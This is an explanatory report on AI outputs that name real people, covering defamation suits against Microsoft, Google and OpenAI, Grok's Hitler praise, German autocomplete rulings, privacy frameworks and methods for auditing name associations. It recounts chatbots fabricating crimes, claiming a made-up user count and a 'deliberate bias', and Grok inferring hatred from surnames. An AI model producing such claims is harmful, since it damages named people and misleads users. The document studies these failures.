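*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that fame alone does not explain mix-ups between scientists. This is only indirect evidence about namesakes, because those scientists had different names.

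Asking about "Jane Doe from Stuttgart" instead of "Jane Doe" helps to identify her but makes the result harder to interpret. If the model then gives German as her native language, it may have used only the city.

Context can also make models more willing to guess. *Breaking the Benchmark* (2025), which Staufer and colleagues cite for this risk, added scenarios to questions that did not contain enough information for an answer. With the scenarios, eight models gave a definite answer about 49% to 61% of the time, more often than without them. In *Contextual StereoSet* (2026), framing a prompt as overheard gossip made five of six models choose stereotypes 3 to 7 percentage points more often. Neither study tested facts about named individuals, so the size of the effect in an audit is unknown.

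Extra details can also hide an association. When Staufer put up to four true facts about a person before the probe, true values came first less often in every model. Staufer's explanation is that the added facts make more continuations plausible, which leaves less probability for the correct one. Researchers could separate the effects by giving an invented Stuttgart resident the same context and seeing which answers change with the name.

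These audits do not show how often an association would come up in ordinary use. Staufer and Morehouse sent their prompts through developer interfaces, which have fewer safety filters than consumer chatbots, and required answers of about one word. An association may also have no effect on how a model treats a name in another task. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) gives the example of a model that links a surname to an elite university. To find out whether the model would favour that surname in hiring, researchers have to test its hiring decisions directly, using the same application under different names.

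## Reported incidents and the lawsuits that followed

Software has generated false statements about named people. A musician lost a concert as a result, and several people sued the companies behind the software. The plaintiffs in the suits described here objected to whole claims, such as that they had murdered women, stolen money or joined a riot. None of these suits is about a model that merely completed a first name.

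Much of the information about these cases comes from the plaintiffs' complaints, which contain allegations, not findings. When a company asks a US judge to dismiss a case at the start, the judge assumes the allegations are true. If the judge refuses to dismiss it, the plaintiff may collect evidence but has not yet proved anything. Of the American suits below, only Mark Walters's case against OpenAI has ended in a judgment based on evidence.

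### What a plaintiff has to prove

Defamation is a false statement that harms someone's reputation, and libel is defamation in writing. The details differ between US states. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, sets out five elements under Delaware law:

1. The statement is defamatory in character.
2. The defendant published it to a third party, meaning anyone other than the plaintiff.
3. It refers to the plaintiff.
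4. A third party would understand that it is defamatory.
5. It injured the plaintiff.

Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public figures have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Private individuals can often win by showing only that the defendant was careless.

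If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. This is difficult when a language model wrote the sentence, because nobody at the company chose the words or read them before the user did. Plaintiffs therefore try to show that they told the company about the error and that it let the software keep repeating it.

Section 230, a US law, usually protects websites from liability for what other people post. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it doesn't protect companies from claims over text their own AI systems generate.

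GPT-2 XL's completion of "Richard" with "B. Spencer" would not satisfy the first element of defamation, a false statement, because a name alone is neither true nor false. The output does identify a real man, and the researchers who read it were third parties, but a phone book entry also identifies people to third parties without defaming them. Spencer is also a public figure, so he would have to prove actual malice. Another man named Richard would have an even weaker case, because the output doesn't refer to him.

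If a longer output added that Richard B. Spencer is a white supremacist, that would be a claim about him, but one that the ADL and the Southern Poverty Law Center both support. The same sentence could defame a different Richard B. Spencer if readers thought it was about him.

The prompt can also add a claim to a completion that is only a name. Suppose a user types "The driver who killed a woman in Charlottesville was Richard" and the model adds "B. Spencer". The result is a false accusation, because the driver was James Alex Fields Jr. Because the model completed the name in an accusation the user wrote, a legal assessment has to consider the prompt and the output together.

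### Mistaken for a convicted criminal

Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran who teaches about aerospace. Knowing Machines explains that Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name is spelled differently, belonged to the Portland Seven, a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Microsoft's search engine Bing produced a summary that introduced "Jeffrey Battle, also known as The Aerospace Professor" and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". *Defamation in the AI Era*, an overview by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, attributes the merging of the two men's biographies to the word "however". Each statement is true of one of the men, so a program that checked the statements one at a time against reliable sources could have approved both.

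The veteran sued Microsoft for $25 million in July 2023, without a lawyer, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The court never considered whether the summary was defamatory, because the terms of service for his Microsoft account require US users to take disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. The terms cover Bing and define a dispute "as broad as it can be". *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2024) records that he opened the account in 2003 and, according to Microsoft, clicked to acknowledge updated terms on 12 October 2023, three months after he sued.

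On 23 October 2024 the court ordered arbitration and paused the lawsuit. There is no public report of the outcome. Many other people who find a false summary of themselves on Bing presumably have Microsoft accounts too, so the same arbitration clause could keep their complaints out of court.

In December 2025 Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, said that the Sipekne'katik First Nation had confronted him with an AI Overview, the summary that Google's software writes above its search results. The First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, had believed the summary and cancelled his concert. It later apologised to him publicly.

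According to his statement of claim, the summary falsely stated that MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reported that he said the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. If so, the software conflated two men who shared a surname but may have had different first names. MacIsaac also said he feared for his safety when he went on stage a few days later.

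MacIsaac sued in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million, arguing that the AI Overview had a defective design and that Google should be as liable as if a human spokesperson had made the accusations. Google had said in December that it uses such mistakes to improve the system. On 29 July 2026 he discontinued the suit, before any court had tested his claims. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that the notice gave no reason and that neither he nor Google answered questions from the Canadian Press about it. People end lawsuits for many reasons, including cost and private settlements, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the summary was accurate. The cancelled concert and the apology remain the clearest evidence in any of these cases that a false AI summary changed how others treated someone.

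The third case is still in court. James "Jimmy" Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he worked as a prison informant for the FBI, collecting evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Keene's conviction was later expunged, and his memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

Keene alleges that four AI Overviews in May and June 2025 gave false information about him. They allegedly stated that he:

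- was serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions
- was serving that sentence for the murders of three women
- "was convicted of drug trafficking"
- was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina

The first three allegedly appeared after a search for his net worth, and the fourth after someone asked whether he was still alive. Hall is the one serving a life sentence, so the error probably came from conflating the two men. Their names are not similar, but any text about the memoir or the series mentions both. No court has determined how the error arose.

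On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois let Keene proceed with his claims about all of these except the one about drug trafficking, as Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reported. Google had argued that it warns users in a disclaimer that AI Overviews "may include mistakes". Keene replied that his lawyer's test searches had shown no disclaimer, and the judge left that factual dispute for later.

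Google also argued that users could check the Wikipedia page that each summary linked to. That page did not contain the false statements. Durkin was not persuaded, because readers would discover the error only if they opened the link, and the summary gave them no reason to. He thought the citation would instead make the summary look like a report of verifiable facts. His account of how people read search results is sound, but he was ruling on the complaint alone, with no evidence yet on how many users see the disclaimer or open the links.

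Keene's amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges that the sentence about Butner was still appearing on 15 June 2026, about a year after he first complained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he says that Google apologised privately and called the statements an unknown error by its AI platform. The dates of his complaints matter because he counts as a limited public figure, so the actual malice rule applies. If he can prove that the people responsible knew about a specific false sentence and could have stopped it, its appearance a year later would be much stronger evidence of recklessness than the first mistake.

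Some of the newer statements give Keene a weaker case. AI Overviews allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July 2026 and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Keene says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin, but he did plead guilty to a drug conspiracy. These statements therefore exaggerate his own past, whereas the earlier ones attributed someone else's past to him. Google could argue that "kingpin" is a loose description rather than a factual claim.

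The amended complaint is also inconsistent about money. Its first page demands at least $2,500,000, but a later paragraph asks for "$250.000.000", with full stops instead of commas. Google had not responded by Bot Mutiny's 15 October report, and there is no report of a later ruling.

### An invented accusation of embezzlement

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, an American radio host who discusses gun rights, of embezzling the foundation's money. The real complaint did not mention Walters. ChatGPT fabricated the accusation rather than confusing him with an embezzler of the same name.

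Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost on 19 May 2025. The judge ruled on summary judgment, after both sides had gathered evidence but without a trial. One reason was the judge's conclusion that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the accusation as fact. The journalist had received what he called "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT before, had accepted terms that warned of incorrect output, and had seen further disclaimers. He had also received a response that ChatGPT could not provide the information he wanted.

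Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool even though it knew the model could make things up. The judge ruled that knowing the model makes mistakes in general was not enough, and found no evidence that anyone at the company could have known that this particular output would probably be false.

The court found for OpenAI on the evidence in this case, but it did not rule that AI companies in general are not liable for what their models invent. Only one reader saw the accusation, and he had good reason to doubt it. Durkin distinguished Keene's case on that ground, because someone who types a name into an ordinary search engine wants facts and has not asked an AI model to write anything. The same false sentence could therefore have different legal consequences in a chat window than above a list of search results.

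Walters had also not warned OpenAI before the error occurred. Keene and Starbuck both say that they warned Google and that its software kept defaming them, which could supply the proof of fault that Walters lacked.

Browning (2026), in *Libel by Chatbot?*, also discusses Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT described as a guilty party in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. This error doesn't fit neatly into conflation or fabrication, because the model gave Hood the wrong role in a real scandal. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 but never took the case to court.

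The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes two American lawsuits from that year in which the plaintiffs allege that AI summaries overstated the accusations in published documents. Newspapers regularly face claims of this kind, so courts have more experience with them than with claims about wholly invented stories.

### A politician described as a terrorist

In 2022 a colleague of Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, asked Meta's experimental chatbot BlenderBot 3 who was a terrorist. It answered with Schaake's full name, attributed the claim to "some governments and two international organizations", and then described her political career correctly.

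No source supported the accusation. Meta told the New York Times in 2023 that the model had combined two unrelated pieces of information into an incorrect sentence, but it did not publish a trace that outsiders could check. Schaake did not sue. Later versions of BlenderBot appeared to have corrected the error, and Meta closed the project in 2023.

Much of the harm here came from the question, because answering "Who is a terrorist?" with only a name still accuses that person. The model also had to supply a name to fit a description, the reverse of the task in the 2020 experiment. Declining to name anyone, or asking what the user meant, would have been better.

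### Robby Starbuck and the link to Richard Spencer

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google for defamation. According to his complaint, he discovered in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely tying him to a "notorious white supremacist". Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) identifies this person as Richard Spencer. Starbuck also alleges that Bard would provide arguments for his execution when asked.

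If the allegation is true, Bard connected Spencer's name to another living person, and such a claim can be false and can harm that person. An association between a political activist and Spencer could have come from articles that mention both, but the complaint doesn't establish its source.

According to Adams's opinion, Starbuck's suit rests on 22 outputs dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025, long after Google had merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini. None of them mentions Spencer or white supremacists. The earlier Bard outputs are in the case only because they might help show that Google knew it had a problem. Starbuck did not sue over the link to Spencer, although Claims Journal, in a report from Bloomberg, described the ruling of 24 July 2026 as letting him pursue claims about what Bard had written, including that link.

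Nine of the 22 outputs concern sexual misconduct, including accusations of rape. Four place Starbuck in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others give him a criminal record, a fictitious ex-wife and a guilty plea after he supposedly shot a man in the leg. The complaint, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quoted at length, calls all of them "provably false". Google did not argue that they were true, but this does not establish that they are false, because its request to dismiss the case did not address their truth.

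Google's first of three arguments was that Starbuck had not shown that the 22 outputs reached anyone else. He had described, without naming them, two people who approached him in 2025. One asked about assault accusations, and the other believed that he had joined the riot. He also alleged that Google's AI had generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users.

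Google replied that Starbuck could not reasonably claim that its AI routinely gives false information and also rely on what it said. Adams still accepted the figure for the time being, because she could not rule out that the software kept track of its users and had given the correct number.

The figure is very weak evidence about the world, because a language model cannot count other people's conversations unless its developer has connected it to records of them. A model can make up an exact number, just as it can make up a criminal record. Google's logs would be a much better source, and Starbuck can ask for them as the case proceeds.

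Google's second argument was that Starbuck had not alleged facts that could show actual malice. Both sides agreed, for the purposes of this ruling, that he is a public figure. Adams pointed to several allegations that might support malice:

- Starbuck complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee corresponded with him about the problem.
- He sent written notices to Google, which its legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 outputs.
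- The software allegedly invented sources for its claims.
- It allegedly admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagree.

The notices are the most promising of these. They would matter most if they identified the same false claims that later appeared, but neither side had given the court copies, so Adams did not know what they contained. She reasoned, in Starbuck's favour, that they might have listed all 22 statements and might have reached the people who could correct them. He will need evidence for both. The notices can't have quoted outputs generated after they were sent, so at most they could have warned Google about earlier versions of the same accusations.

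The supposed admission of bias has the same weakness as the user count. A chatbot has no special access to its developers' motives, and a user can often get it to agree with an accusation by pressing the point. Google argued that manipulative questions had produced the answer. Adams did not reject that explanation, but she could not assume it was true at this stage. She called the theory "sensational" and left it to be decided on the evidence.

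Google's third argument concerned damages. The company said that the case fell under the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, and that courts there do not presume damage to a reputation. Adams found that Starbuck's account of emotional distress would be enough in either state. Starbuck cited death threats against him and said he feared for his family's safety, more so after the murder of the commentator Charlie Kirk.

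Adams refused to dismiss any part of the case. Delaware's standard is more lenient than that of federal courts, such as the one hearing Keene's case. A complaint in Delaware survives if success is reasonably conceivable, while a federal claim must be plausible. Adams wrote that her account of the facts should "convey no agreement with the truth of the matters asserted". She also didn't have to decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its request to dismiss that it can.

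Disclaimers may matter later. Google says it warns users about errors, but the complaint did not include the warnings, and Adams declined to consider them without knowing what each user had seen. If the evidence shows prominent warnings, Google's position will be closer to OpenAI's in the Walters case, but Google would still have to answer the claim that it knew about the accusations and did nothing.

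No later ruling in the case has been reported as of early December 2026. Starbuck had previously sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the Capitol riot and later dropped that suit.

### Grok's praise of Hitler

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in public replies on the social network X. When a user asked which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with posts that appeared to celebrate the deaths of children in floods in Texas, Grok chose Hitler. In related replies it treated an account's Jewish-sounding surname as a sign of hatred towards white people and called itself "MechaHitler".

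xAI apologised and blamed a change to the instructions and software around the model, not the model itself. According to the company, old code had been active for 16 hours and made Grok likely to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The instructions had told it to match the tone of a post and not to fear offending people who were "politically correct". xAI said that it had removed the code.

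This explanation fits the timing, and it resembles the experiments in which a change of character made GPT-4o praise Nazi leaders. But the instructions did not mention Hitler, so they are only part of the cause. The model could already produce that answer, and the new context made it more likely. xAI did not publish a test of the same model on the same posts with and without the old code, which would have shown how much the code contributed.

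Grok's replies praising Hitler could hurt Jewish users and anyone whose surname Grok treated as suspicious. They didn't defame Hitler, because they praised him and he is dead. Grok also inferred people's beliefs from their surnames, which are no evidence of belief. That inference is more relevant to this report than Grok's choice of Hitler.

### Words that a search engine suggests

The closest legal precedent for a name completion predates these language models. On 14 May 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on Google's autocomplete, which suggests words as a user types a search. A businessman and his company, which sold food supplements and cosmetics online, had complained that typing his name brought up the suggestions "Scientology" and "fraud".

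The lower courts in Cologne had rejected the claim, but the Federal Court of Justice disagreed with them about what the suggestions meant. It held that a user would understand them to express a factual connection between the man and the negative words. His name and one more word could therefore violate his rights if the connection was false, even though they didn't form a sentence.

The court held that Google became responsible once it knew of a violation and failed to prevent it from happening again. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance. The 2013 ruling settled this principle, but the court sent the case back to Cologne for a new decision.

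Applied to language models, this goes further than the American elements seem to, because it treats two words side by side as a statement. It still would not easily cover a model that completes "Richard" with "B. Spencer". Google added "fraud" to a full name that already identified the businessman. "Richard" alone identifies nobody, and adding "B. Spencer" only connects Spencer with his own first name.

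The German court's ruling would fit much better if a search box suggested "Richard Spencer" whenever someone typed "Robby Starbuck". Users might reasonably infer that the two men were connected, and if they weren't, the suggestion could violate Starbuck's rights under the court's reasoning. Whether a suggestion implies something about a person thus depends on whether the text before it already identifies that person.

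A more recent German case involved both autocomplete and generated text. On 28 May 2026, the Munich I Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against Google over AI Overviews about two publishing companies, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Users had searched for one of the publishers with the word "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview presented the suspicion as fact, with the claim that the company "is known for dubious business practices".

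The court found that the software had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. It ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine. The publishers had sent Google a formal demand to stop earlier in 2026, but Google had not corrected the information, according to ASIS International. Google argued that the content was not its own. The court rejected this argument because an AI Overview does more than list links.

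The Munich court held Google directly responsible for the AI Overview as Google's own statement. That is stricter than the rule for autocomplete, under which Google's duty began when it learned of a violation. The difference makes sense because a suggested word leaves the user to imagine the connection, while the AI Overview stated it and added details such as subscription traps. But the Munich decision is a preliminary injunction from a court of first instance, and it concerns companies, not private individuals.

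The case also shows that suggestions that look harmless on their own can be risky. "Scam" was only a proposed search term, but a user who accepted it gave the AI model a leading question, and the model answered yes.

### Why lawsuits don't reveal how common the problem is

According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the two suits of June 2026 were only the eighth and ninth in US courts over allegedly defamatory AI output. Haynes Boone similarly describes a handful of reported cases, most of them settled or still in progress. So few lawsuits among more than a billion AI users do not show that false accusations are extremely rare, because a false statement leads to a lawsuit only after a long series of unlikely steps.

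Before anyone can sue, someone has to see the statement and tell the person it describes. MacIsaac learned of his because a concert organiser confronted him. If an employer reads a false summary and rejects an applicant without saying why, the applicant has no way to find out. The person must then save a copy, find a lawyer or manage without one, and be willing to repeat the accusation in a public document. Some people complain to a data-protection authority instead, and others, like Schaake, take no legal action.

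Keene, MacIsaac, Starbuck and Walters, who did sue, are also unusual because they all had public careers. More people search for their names, and there is more text about them for a model to mix up. Their cases aren't enough to show whether well-known people are more likely to be the subject of false claims or only more likely to hear about them. Models might produce fewer false summaries about private individuals, but those people might be less able to get them corrected.

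A single screenshot can prove that a statement appeared, but not how often. If an AI summary contained a false accusation in one of every hundred searches for a name, someone who searched once would have a 99% chance of missing it, while a plaintiff who searched 300 times would have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so the two could honestly report different results. Repeated searches by a plaintiff's lawyer can therefore show that an error persists without showing how many ordinary users saw it.

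The only number in the lawsuits that suggests scale, the 2.8 million users in Starbuck's complaint, came from the chatbot. To estimate the rate of false claims, researchers would have to draw a random sample of names, run the same searches many times on different days and check every claim against reliable records. Companies could do this more easily with their own logs, which also show how many people saw each answer. Discovery in the Keene and Starbuck cases might bring some of those logs into court, but only for two names.

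## How to judge the harm of a generated name

Defamation law covers only some of the ways a generated name can hurt someone. A correct home address isn't defamatory, but it can help a stalker find the person who lives there. A screening program that marks down everyone named Richard treats them unfairly without making a false statement about any of them. Judging such outputs takes broader criteria, and people disagree about what those should be.

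### A warning about the training data

Shwartz and colleagues see GPT-2 XL's completion of "Richard" with "B. Spencer" as a reason to investigate where the training text came from. They also worry that systems built on such models will treat people unfairly because of their first names. On this view, the completion matters as a sign of a wider problem, even if that particular output hurts nobody.

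The best reply is that the symptom has too many possible causes. A model trained only on respectable newspapers might still produce Spencer's name.

That is a good argument against treating the completion as evidence of extremist sources, but a weaker one against checking, since anyone who has the training data can search it for a name fairly easily. The completion is also poor evidence of unfairness. In Wang and Song's direct test with job applicants, sharing only a celebrity's first name made no reliable difference.

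### Only a reflection of what people write

Others would say that the output harms nobody, because the model only repeats a pattern in public text, Spencer is notorious, and the output contains nothing false about him.

Search companies used to defend themselves in a similar way. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2024) recounts that search engines posted disclaimers that called offensive results "organic" or "what was happening on the web", while patching the worst suggestions, such as "evil" as a completion of "are Jews". Google later began to moderate hateful or prejudicial suggestions about race, religion and similar characteristics.

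The best reply to the reflection argument is that developers choose what a model reflects when they select the training text and the rule for picking tokens. The training text also covers a few people far more than everyone else. Suggestions reach users who weren't looking for them, and Leidinger and Rogers cite research on "incidental learning", in which people pick up discriminatory associations from such suggestions.

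The argument that a model only reflects its training text is mostly right when the model just completes a name. It doesn't work when the model fabricates a conviction, because nobody wrote that. It is also no defense when the model gives out a private address, because a more accurate address does more harm.

### Whether information fits its setting

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test, contextual integrity, under which people should gather and pass on information only in ways that suit the setting and follow its norms. She was writing about public surveillance, where older theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers. Under her theory, information that is available in one setting isn't necessarily appropriate to share in another.

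Nissenbaum, in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information by five parameters. Suppose that Orvane Tarrow, the baker, gives his home address to a bakers' association. The association prints it in a members' newsletter, which ends up on the web and in a model's training text:

| Parameter | The newsletter | A chat model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The association | The company running the model |
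| Recipient | Other members | Anyone who asks |
| Subject | Tarrow | Tarrow |
| Information type | Home address | Home address |
| Transmission principle | Members may use it to contact each other | No conditions |

The address is the same in both columns, but the recipients and the conditions have changed.

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis explains how to judge a flow of information created by new technology. The assessor finds an established setting that resembles the new one and checks whether the flow follows its norms. If it doesn't, the flow is suspect, and the assessor then considers whether it still serves broader moral and political values or the purposes of the setting. For example, scholars have compared search engines to public libraries. A library that passed on a reader's borrowing history would usually break the norms, so a search company that shares search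 histories is also suspect. The sharing might still be acceptable if its only purpose was to put users in touch with relevant experts.

Spencer's name easily passes this test because newspapers published it for the general public, the same audience the model gives it to. Tarrow's address fails because members received it for a limited purpose, and giving it to strangers doesn't help the association or its members.

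Diamantis, a law professor, makes the best objection to the theory, which is that its results are too uncertain. He cites earlier critics who argued that conscientious analysts could apply it to the same facts and disagree. For example, giving out an address on request is normal if a chat model is like a phone book, but not if it is like a librarian. Diamantis expects this uncertainty to favour companies in court, because they have more money and experience than the individuals who sue them.

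His prediction is about judges, so it matters less to a researcher who uses the five parameters as a checklist. The choice of comparison is still a problem, and an assessor should at least state which comparison they chose. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that research on language models applies contextual integrity without its basic principles. They also warn that such studies overlook how much a model's answers depend on the wording of the prompt and the position of items in it.

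Contextual integrity is also little help in judging fabricated claims. The claim that Tarrow went to prison was made up, so there was no information for anyone to pass on. An assessor therefore has to check separately whether a claim is true.

### Four groups who could be harmed

**The person named.** Spencer loses almost nothing when a model writes his name. A private person could lose a job over an invented crime.

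A generated name can harm other people who have the same full name. A true sentence about the white supremacist Richard B. Spencer could harm a dentist with that name more than it harms the white supremacist, because patients may think it is about the dentist.

People who share just the first name are at risk only if a system built on the model counts that name against them. There are too many Richards for a reader to connect the completion with any one of them.

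A user who trusts a false accusation may repeat it and be held responsible for it. A user can also be harmed by an output that harms nobody else, such as an email draft that introduces a friend under a white supremacist's name.

### Seven questions and six outputs

An assessor can work through these questions:

1. Does the output, read together with the prompt, make a claim?
2. Is the claim true?
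3. Can a reader tell which person it is about?
4. Is that person a public figure, and does the information concern their public role?
5. Did the prompt call for a real person?
6. How often does the output occur?
7. Who will see it?

The table applies the first five to six outputs. For the last four, assume that the user asked about the person by name.

| Output | Claim? | True? | Identifiable? | Public? | Real person called for? | Likely harm |
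|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Richard", continued with "B. Spencer" | No | – | Yes | Yes | No | Very little |
| "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Richard B. Spencer" | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the user's own friend | Embarrassment for the user |
| "Richard B. Spencer is a white supremacist" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little, except to namesakes |
| "Robert B. Spencer ran the National Policy Institute" | Yes | No, Richard did | Yes | Yes | Yes | Serious damage to Robert's reputation |
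| "Orvane Tarrow went to prison for fraud" | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Severe |
| Orvane Tarrow's home address | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Severe if someone wants to find him |

The "best friend" sentence is hypothetical. GPT-2 XL's most probable next token after that prompt, with a probability of 20.0%, was not a surname. If the model did write the sentence, it would make the user's claim of friendship false. The user would probably notice before sending it, but an automatic system that fills in and sends invitations might not.

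A statement about Spencer's politics is acceptable if it is true, but giving Tarrow's correct address is dangerous because it would lead an angry visitor to Tarrow's house. A wrong address isn't safe either, because it would send the visitor to someone else's house.

Whether the prompt asked for a real person matters most for fiction. If a novelist asks for an invented fraudster and the model gives the name of a real baker, neither the novelist nor the baker could have expected the problem. If the novelist had asked about the baker, a real name would have been the right answer, and the only error would be calling the baker a fraudster.

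Frequency and audience aren't in the table because they depend on the product. Suppose 50 people a year look up Tarrow and 1% of the answers contain the false conviction. On average, one person will see it every two years, but that person could be a bank employee deciding on his loan, and that one answer could do more damage than a million completions of "Richard" with Spencer's name.

### How to measure the problem

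Measuring how often a model generates a name requires many samples, drawn at the settings users get. Even if a name never appears in 1,000 samples, the model could still generate it up to about 0.3% of the time.

The test also needs several prompts, chosen before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a researcher can keep rewording the prompt until an extremist appears and report only that wording. Shwartz and colleagues' four prompts are a reasonable start.

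To put a result in proportion, researchers can compare the model's probability for a person with that person's share of everyone who has the first name:

R = P(person | first name) / (1/N) = P(person | first name) × N

N is the number of people with the first name, so one person's share is 1/N. If R is 1, the model generates this person's full name as often as a random draw from those N people would.

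Suppose a model continues "Richard" with Spencer's full name in six of 1,000 samples, or 0.6%. If N is the number of American boys named Richard at birth, R is 0.006 × 2,387,091, or about 14,300. With only six hits, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.2% to 1.3%, so R could be anywhere from about 5,000 to 31,000. The birth count includes people who have died and leaves out Richards born abroad, but correcting it would not change the order of magnitude.

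Any famous person will have a very high R. For Donald Trump, GPT-2 XL's 70.8% for "Trump" gives an R of 0.708 × 1,275,459, or about 903,000. An R of 14,300 therefore shows that models favour famous people, but not that they favour extremists.

Comparison names can help separate the two. Researchers could pair each extremist with a non-extremist who has had a similar amount of news coverage, and see whether the extremists have higher values of R. If the training text is available, they could also replace 1/N with the person's share of all mentions of people with that first name. If Spencer accounts for 0.6% of the Richards in the text, a model that names him 0.6% of the time matches its training text. If he accounts for 0.06%, the model names him at ten times that rate, and the training text alone can't explain the result.

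For claims about a person, researchers also need to test invented names to control for base-rate guessing. Staufer and colleagues add that an audit should specify what counts as an association, what outputs alone can prove, how much evidence is enough and what the evidence is for. They recommend this partly because some readers of their work took a correct answer as proof of memorisation.

Even the truth of an answer can be hard to score. People change jobs and move house, so an answer may be out of date rather than invented. Staufer and colleagues also cite "Anna's father was a good cook", which combines a family relationship with an opinion that no database can confirm. Their probes work only in English and Latin script, so they would miss errors that appear when the same name is written in Arabic or Chinese.

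### Chat models tested like a search box

Leidinger and Rogers adapted a method from research on search engines. They gave seven open chat models unfinished questions, such as "Why are" or "How should" followed by the name of a social group, and let each model write up to 20 more tokens. They used more than 170 groups, including nationalities, religions and age groups. They then used automatic classifiers to detect refusals and toxic language, and to rate how positive the text was and how favourably it portrayed the group.

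They ran the test with and without a safety instruction, and with and without the usual markers around the user's turn. Without the markers, a chat model has to continue bare text, as GPT-2 XL did.

| Model | Refusals | Toxic responses | Toxic, with safety instruction | Toxic, without chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 71.6% | 1 | 2 | 136 |
| Mistral | 62.0% | 6 | 3 | 148 |
| Qwen1.5 | 40.4% | 1 | 8 | 106 |
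| Zephyr | 18.3% | 6 | 7 | 146 |
| Sailor | 8.4% | 12 | 60 | 148 |
| Starling | 7.0% | 0 | 1 | 155 |
| Falcon | 0.0% | 162 | 222 | 90 |

Removing the markers greatly increased the number of toxic responses from every model except Falcon, whose training had not included them. A chat model can evidently retain associations that don't appear in its usual format. A test of first names should therefore include prompts with and without the markers, and the results for ordinary conversations should count most when judging harm to users.

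The safety instruction was less useful than Leidinger and Rogers suggest. In their published counts, toxic responses fell only for Mistral, though they write that the instruction reduced them for all models except Sailor and Falcon. Some of the changes are too small to mean much. The instruction did make most models' responses more positive in tone.

Refusals are a poor measure of safety because a model can answer harmlessly without declining. Starling rarely refused, yet it produced no toxic responses in its normal format. Refusals are also hard to count. The two automatic methods agreed on only 77% of responses, and Falcon sometimes completed a stereotype before apologising for it. A program that checks only the start of an answer would miss the apology, and one that searches the whole answer for an apology could miss the stereotype.

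Several models often refused prompts with the word "gay" but seldom refused those with "bisexual" or "asexual". Developers could treat names just as unevenly by blocking a few notorious ones but not similar ones, so a test should include people who have never caused a scandal.

This study is more useful as a guide to testing than as evidence about current products. It covered groups instead of individuals, used only English, drew one sample per prompt and tested fairly small models available in March 2024.

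### What developers' rules say about real people

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version lists inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person among the errors a model might make, and notes that social media may amplify it. Tarrow's invented conviction and the confusion of Robert Spencer with Richard are both examples. OpenAI wants its models to reduce the damage by avoiding factual mistakes and expressing uncertainty.

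Under the rules on extremism, models must not praise, endorse or aid extremist agendas that promote violence, but they may discuss them factually. Merely naming Spencer or accurately describing his politics does not break these rules. Separately, models should not gratuitously insult individuals by default, but a user can override this, for example by asking the model to roast them.

The fairness rule is the most relevant one for people who share only a first name with someone notorious. In OpenAI's example, a model must give the same mathematical proof the same score whether the student is named Mike or Maria. The example is about gender, but the rule requires models to ignore irrelevant details in general, so it should also protect someone named Richard.

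OpenAI doesn't treat all personal information as off limits. If a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should produce it. Contextual integrity supports this, since the numbers go back to the person who supplied them. Giving the same number to a stranger would be a different flow of information.
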